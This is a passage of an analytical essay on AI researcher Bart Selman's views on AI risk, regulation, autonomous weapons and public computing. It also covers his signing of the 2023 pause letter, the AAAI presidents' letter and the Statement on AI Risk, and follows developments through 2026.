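Mathematics was Selman's main example of superhuman ability that people would enjoy. He expected machines to produce proofs very different from human ones, some a billion steps long. AIhub's *Bart Selman’s presidential address at #AAAI2022* (2022) describes one that already existed. It concerns sequences *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, in which every term is +1 or −1 and the sum *x*_d + *x*_2d + … + *x*_kd stays between −2 and 2 for every *d* and *k*. In 2014, a satisfiability solver proved in more than a billion steps that the longest such sequence has 1,160 terms. Selman thought that a version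 of the Sokoban method scaled up a hundred or a thousand times might make broader mathematical discoveries, but that this was still far off.

It took less than five years, though by a different route. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, found "some alien craziness" at the centre of its proof and could not read the paper without help from AI. Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Anthropic's models proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every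 step. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this problem a "warmup" for P versus NP.

Selman was therefore right that machines would find important proofs in ways that seem strange to people. He was also comfortable with such proofs because, he said of the program that finds them, "we know how it works". That is true of a satisfiability solver but much less true of the neural networks behind the 2026 results. In mathematics, Lean makes up for this because it can check a proof however the system found it. Nobody has a comparable check for policy advice, which Selman also hoped to get from AI.

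### How he ranked the dangers

Selman called concentrated wealth the biggest short-term risk. He said the companies with the best AI and the most data would gain such an advantage that a small group might take most of the benefits. His example was a trading firm whose software can weigh a thousand indicators at once. He had long worried about economic harm. Ju (2015), in *Cornell joins pleas for responsible AI research*, quoted him as saying that technology was arguably already destroying more jobs than it created.

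Next he named cyberattacks on infrastructure and convincing fake videos, and then autonomous weapons, which in the worst case "could wipe out humanity". He accepted that "runaway intelligence systems not properly controlled" also posed an existential risk, but he did not know how near it was. He expected more practical threats, such as cyberattacks, to take up most of people's attention first. In an undated statement on the Future of Life Institute's page *Bart Selman*, he argued for working on existential risk anyway, because nobody can fully understand the future path of AI and some research should guard against the worst outcomes.

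This ranking mostly reflects how soon each danger might arrive. A ranking by severity would put human extinction well above inequality. The dangers could also make one another worse. Selman expected voters to rebel against extreme inequality, but Perry asked whether a rebellion could succeed once autonomous weapons had spread, and whether the rich would still need other people's labour. Selman hoped governments would control the weapons before that happened.

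### Weapons treaties and regulation

Selman "definitely" supported international treaties on autonomous weapons. He liked the principle that a human should always make the decision to kill, but he worried that defensive systems may have to react to an incoming aircraft before anyone can decide. He thought experts might have to judge each system separately. He had probably supported a ban since 2015, when the Future of Life Institute (2015) published an open letter against "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots AI powered killer robots could be impossible to turn off* includes his name in a list of signatories that appears to be from that letter. His doubts about defensive systems are compatible with the letter, which asked for a ban only on offensive ones.

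He was hopeful because countries had managed nuclear weapons reasonably well, and because no government would want small groups to buy autonomous weapons. The comparison with nuclear weapons is too optimistic. A nuclear bomb requires rare materials and large facilities that inspectors can look for, whereas an autonomous drone uses much of the same technology as a civilian one, as Selman had noted in his earlier slides. He argued more convincingly that even an imperfect treaty would give governments practice and channels of communication that they could later use for other AI risks.

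Within countries, Selman wanted a mixture of self-regulation and law. He thought companies that make self-driving cars could largely regulate themselves, because nobody will buy a dangerous car. Social networks profit from harmful content and may need laws. Finance worried him most, because firms keep their trading systems secret and may be creating risks that outsiders don't know about, and he had no good solution for that. By this reasoning, the developers of the most powerful AI also need outside regulation, since much of the harm would fall on people who are not their customers, and outsiders often cannot see it coming.

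Selman warned that regulators could easily demand something useless. European policymakers were discussing a right to an explanation of decisions made by AI, but he pointed out that a system can produce a plausible explanation that never mentions race or gender, even if they influenced the decision.

### Sharing research

Selman wanted countries and companies to share their research, because more people would examine each system and agree on safety standards. He regretted that outside researchers could not study AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go. Perry objected that sharing the best systems would bring AGI closer and that nobody could guarantee what the recipients would do with them. Selman conceded that malicious people could use published code, but he still thought openness was safer overall, citing synthetic biology. He added that the United States and China would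 both make rapid progress even if they shared nothing.

That answer is reasonable for large countries but poor for small groups, which cannot build such systems alone and gain the most from free copies. Selman himself had described small groups of bad actors as a global risk. He could have met much of the objection by separating inspection from release, since a company can let outside researchers study a system without giving them a copy.

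Perry then asked why anyone would share an invention that could make all later inventions. Selman replied that science has no endpoint, and that even a country with the best AI would face rivals with nuclear weapons. The threat of war might restrain such a country, but relying on that threat is dangerous, and it gives the country little reason to share.

### Publicly available computing

Selman's most concrete proposal was a national AI infrastructure, with large datasets and computing facilities open to almost every organisation. It came from Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*. Yolanda Gil of the University of Southern California was then president of AAAI and Selman was president-elect, and more than 100 researchers contributed. They proposed four parts:

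- open collections of data, software and test facilities
- a series of research challenges
- national research centres, each with about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students
- laboratories in settings such as hospitals and schools

Gil and Selman were mainly worried about research. Companies had the data, the special-purpose computers and many of the engineers but focused on near-term products, while universities lacked the means to study long-term questions. Gil and Selman also recommended training in AI ethics and safety engineering. In 2021, Selman presented the infrastructure to Perry more as a way to keep AI from being concentrated in a few big companies, which connects it to the danger he ranked first.

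He made the case again on 1 May 2024, about a year after signing the pause letter, at a meeting of the National Science Board, which governs the US National Science Foundation. The board had invited him and Horvitz to a panel on "Harnessing AI for Good" (National Science Board, 2024). In his slides, *The State of AI*, Selman noted that companies owned the best models, such as GPT-4. He argued that universities needed "shared top-level AI resources" to advance science and develop safe AI, and suggested a national "ScienceGPT", perhaps through a partnership between government and industry. According to the board's minutes, Horvitz called for access to computing, so the two former chairs of the 2008–09 panel seem to have agreed on this as well. That December, *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) cited the roadmap alongside the government's plan for a National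 AI Research Resource, though this doesn't show that the roadmap shaped the plan.

Public computing would help universities test commercial systems and do safety research that companies neglect, but it would do less about concentrated wealth. Selman also said in his slides that larger networks with more good data perform better. A public model would therefore soon fall behind unless the government kept matching the richest companies' spending.

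## The open letters of 2023 and Selman's position since

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Within eleven weeks, Selman had signed three public documents: the pause letter, a letter by AAAI's presidents that does not mention a pause, and a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause had to be public and verifiable and cover every key developer, and that governments should impose one if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by independent experts, to ensure that systems following them were safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking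 of large stocks of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

FLI argued mainly that AI had begun to compete with people at general tasks while labs raced to build systems that nobody, including their makers, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It raised the risks of propaganda, job losses and loss of control of civilisation, and said "unelected tech leaders" should not decide such matters. It also cited OpenAI's statement that labs might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and limits on how fast their computing power grew. FLI said that point had come.

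Kahn (2023) covered the letter on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. By 5 May, the letter had 27,565 signatures. Selman is third on FLI's list of prominent signatories, after deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Russell.

In 2017, Selman said that people should not stop AI. The pause letter is compatible with that, because FLI exempted AI development in general and wanted labs to keep making existing systems safer and more accurate. People could also have kept using GPT-4, so a pause would have delayed only the benefits that needed a more powerful model.

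His earlier argument about containment does not conflict with the pause either, because the argument was about techniques, and the pause would have restricted an activity, very large training runs.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose a precedent that fits Selman's record less well. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) pointed to the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar, a comparison Selman had played down in both the interim report and his slides. But FLI wrote the answers itself and warned that they might not reflect the signatories' views, so Selman need not have changed his mind about 1975. The comparison is also better than his slides suggest, because FLI, like the biologists, wanted to stop only particular experiments.

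### Objections to a pause

Andrew Ng, who had served on the 2008–09 panel, called the proposal a "terrible idea". He argued that better models would help people in fields such as education and healthcare. He also argued that only governments could make every team stop, and he thought such intervention would be bad policy. His first argument depends on how large the risks are. If they are small, even a short delay does more harm than good, but a real reduction in the risk of catastrophe would justify a six-month delay.

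Critics also asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. FLI replied that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to every training run above some threshold. For a language model, this amount is roughly 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable parameters and *D* is the number of word fragments it trains on. GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion fragments, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A threshold of 10²⁵ would have allowed a run about 30 times as large as GPT-3's.

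Such a rule is useful because a lab can calculate the figure before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so its rivals could not tell exactly what the limit was. A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

Another objection to the pause was that other countries would catch up. FLI answered that six months was too short for that, and that nobody would win by building a system they could not control. It also admitted that the new rules and institutions it wanted would take longer than six months. A pause short enough to preserve the leading labs' advantage was therefore probably too short for much of the work FLI wanted done. Extending the pause would have renewed the objection, particularly for anyone who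 believed, as Selman did in 2021, that the United States and China would each make rapid progress whatever the other did.

Some critics thought the letter fed hype about AI or drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. On 31 March, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported that four experts whose work FLI had cited were concerned about the letter. FLI replied that discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power mattered too, and that people could work on present and future dangers together.

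FLI cited a 2022 experiment, in which researchers used a drug-discovery model to generate potential biochemical weapons, to show that AI could be dangerous well short of AGI. The report of a later presidential panel, AAAI (2025), explains that the researchers only had to flip a sign to make a system meant to avoid toxic molecules search for them. The experiment is good evidence that AI can be dangerous, but it is poor evidence for the pause because a halt to giant training runs would not have affected such a specialised model.

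No pause followed. Six months later, Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop the companies, which he said were locked in a "race to the bottom". Signing was therefore at least partly a public warning.

### What Selman's signature shows

Two MIT students questioned 37 of the letter's expert signatories through interviews and questionnaires. Many neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many worried mainly about something other than existential risk. Some hoped to give cautious developers a reason to slow down, and others wanted to hurry regulators or inform the public. All the interviewees agreed that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI at an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous speed. The responses show that some people signed without accepting the whole letter, though a sample of 37 out of tens of thousands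 cannot establish how common each motive was.

Peter Stone, another member of the 2008–09 panel, signed the pause letter but said that he did not agree with all of it and was not worried about existential dangers. He wanted people to gain some experience with the current models before companies raced to build the next ones.

Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff wrote the letter in consultation with the heads of several nonprofits and with experts, naming Bengio and Russell among the experts. The other signatories first learned of it when FLI asked them to sign, and FLI accepted that not all of them agreed "a hundred percent". Some early names were fake, but FLI said it had verified those at the top of the list. Selman's signature therefore shows that he was willing to publicly support a call for a pause, but not which of the letter's arguments persuaded him or whether he thought any lab would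 comply.

He does not seem to have published his reasons. That autumn, the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* released a two-part interview with him, on 30 October and 6 November. The description of the second part, AI and You's *177* (2023), lists self-driving cars, language models' ability to combine knowledge from many fields, AI systems as co-authors of research papers, and how far he thought AI had come towards AGI, but does not mention the letter.

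### The letter from AAAI's presidents

Probably in early April 2023, AAAI published a letter by 19 of its current, past and incoming presidents, including Selman, Horvitz and Dietterich. They offered "a balanced perspective" and started with AI's benefits, such as cancer screening, weather prediction and working out the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins. The risks they named were errors, biased recommendations, loss of privacy, new tools for bad actors and effects on jobs. They did not mention extinction or loss of control.

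The presidents wanted governments to pay for research on large models, encourage good risk assessment, "insightfully regulate applications" and stop criminal uses. They asked companies to give university researchers access to their models and to share what they knew about safety. They also urged AAAI's members to do more work on safety and ethics, including AI's longer-term effects.

Much of this matches what Selman had called for earlier. He and Yolanda Gil, another signatory, had called for publicly available computing, and he had also called for outside access to companies' systems. The presidents' suggestion that AI could provide "trusted oversight and guardrails" for other AI resembles the monitoring module in his slides.

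Selman could sign both letters without contradicting himself. The presidents did not reject a pause, and research on models no more powerful than GPT-4 could have continued during one. A six-month pause would also have given universities time to study existing models, if companies had given them access.

The letters differ over how well the risks were being handled. FLI wrote that adequate planning was "not happening", while the presidents described researchers as "hard at work" on the problems. Both descriptions can be true if safety researchers are making progress but the labs are moving faster.

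The difference over regulation matters more. FLI wanted to control the training of powerful models, while the presidents talked about regulating applications. Rules for applications work well when the danger depends on the use, as it does with medical software. They may come too late for a model that a company uses only internally, or one whose dangerous abilities nobody notices before release. Selman could reasonably want both kinds of rule, but he does not seem to have explained how he would combine them.

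The presidents' letter does not mention a pause, but that is little evidence of Selman's own view of one. Nineteen people had to accept the text, and Selman is the only one of them on FLI's list of prominent signatories. The group would probably have left out any demand its members disagreed on.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no argument and makes no demand of any particular government or company. Meyer (2023) covered it on 30 May in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

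The center, a nonprofit, said people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took them seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else knows it. Worried researchers who expect their colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, even if those colleagues are secretly worried too, and a public list of names removes that reason for silence.

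The 2008–09 panel may have had this problem, since McAllester expected an intelligence explosion while his subgroup advised reassuring the public. McAllester signed the statement in 2023, as did his fellow panelists Selman, Horvitz, Sheila McIlraith and Michael Wellman. Ray Kurzweil, whose book some panelists had blamed for creating needless urgency, also signed it.

The statement makes only one claim, so signing it is better evidence of agreement than signing the much longer pause letter. The claim was stronger than those Selman had made before. In 2017 he had said that the existential risk was "not zero" and that a subcommunity of researchers should work on it, but treating it as a global priority on the level of nuclear war requires far more. He could still have thought extinction unlikely, but calling the risk a global priority is hard to reconcile with the panel's old advice.

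The statement does not specifically endorse a pause. Its signatories include Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran the labs that FLI wanted to pause.

The table shows the later positions of 14 of the panel's 25 members. A blank means there is no confirmed signature or membership, so some of the 14 may have signed more than the table shows.

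| Member of the 2008–09 panel | Pause letter | AAAI presidents' letter | Statement on AI Risk | AAAI's 2025 panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bart Selman | signed | signed | signed | member |
| Eric Horvitz | | signed | signed | member |
| Tom Dietterich | | signed | | member |
| Alan Mackworth | | signed | | member |
| Barbara Grosz | | signed | | |
| Tom Mitchell | | signed | | |
| Manuela Veloso | | signed | | |
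| David McAllester | | | signed | |
| Sheila McIlraith | | | signed | |
| Michael Wellman | | | signed | |
| Peter Stone | signed | | | member |
| Oren Etzioni | | | | member |
| Milind Tambe | | | | member |
| Andrew Ng | opposed | | | |

### Selman's record since 2023

AAAI's next presidential panel, on the future of AI research, published its report in March 2025. Selman was a member of the panel, but Russell and Vincent Conitzer, who had both signed the pause letter, chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety. They wrote that AI's rapid advance had made its risks more urgent and that "we currently lack technical and regulatory mechanisms to address them".

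Russell and Conitzer also attributed the field's earlier reticence to its history. AI had gone through several "winters", periods of disappointment after researchers promised too much, and the community had learned not to speculate about the future. This may help explain the 2009 report's tone. Scientists embarrassed by big predictions have a good professional reason to avoid making more, but their reluctance is not evidence that such predictions are false.

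The panel also surveyed the AAAI community and got 475 responses, two-thirds of them from academics. Van der Weij noted in a forum post that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most respondents (77%) gave higher priority to AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than to the direct pursuit of AGI. According to RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025), a minority wanted to halt AGI research until people could fully control such systems, but most either opposed a halt or thought nobody could enforce one.

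These answers predate the mathematical results of autumn 2026, and the same people might be less sceptical now. Doubts about scaling are also a weak reason not to worry, since researchers could reach AGI another way. In the section on ethics and safety, respondents most often chose misinformation (75%), privacy (59%) and responsibility (49%) as pressing ethical challenges. The survey covers the community's views, and Selman's own answers, if he gave any, are not public.

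In October 2025, FLI published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reported that more than 50,000 people had endorsed the ban. It is narrower than the pause letter because it covers only superintelligence, but it has no fixed end date. Selman does not seem to have announced support for it, though with so many signatories this is weak evidence of whether he supports it. Nor does he seem to have said in 2025 or 2026 whether he still favours a pause.

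AI labs, as well as their critics, now propose limits on the pace of AI. In November 2026, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed that labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, The Next Web, November 2026). A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, Reason, November 2026), but it has not become law.
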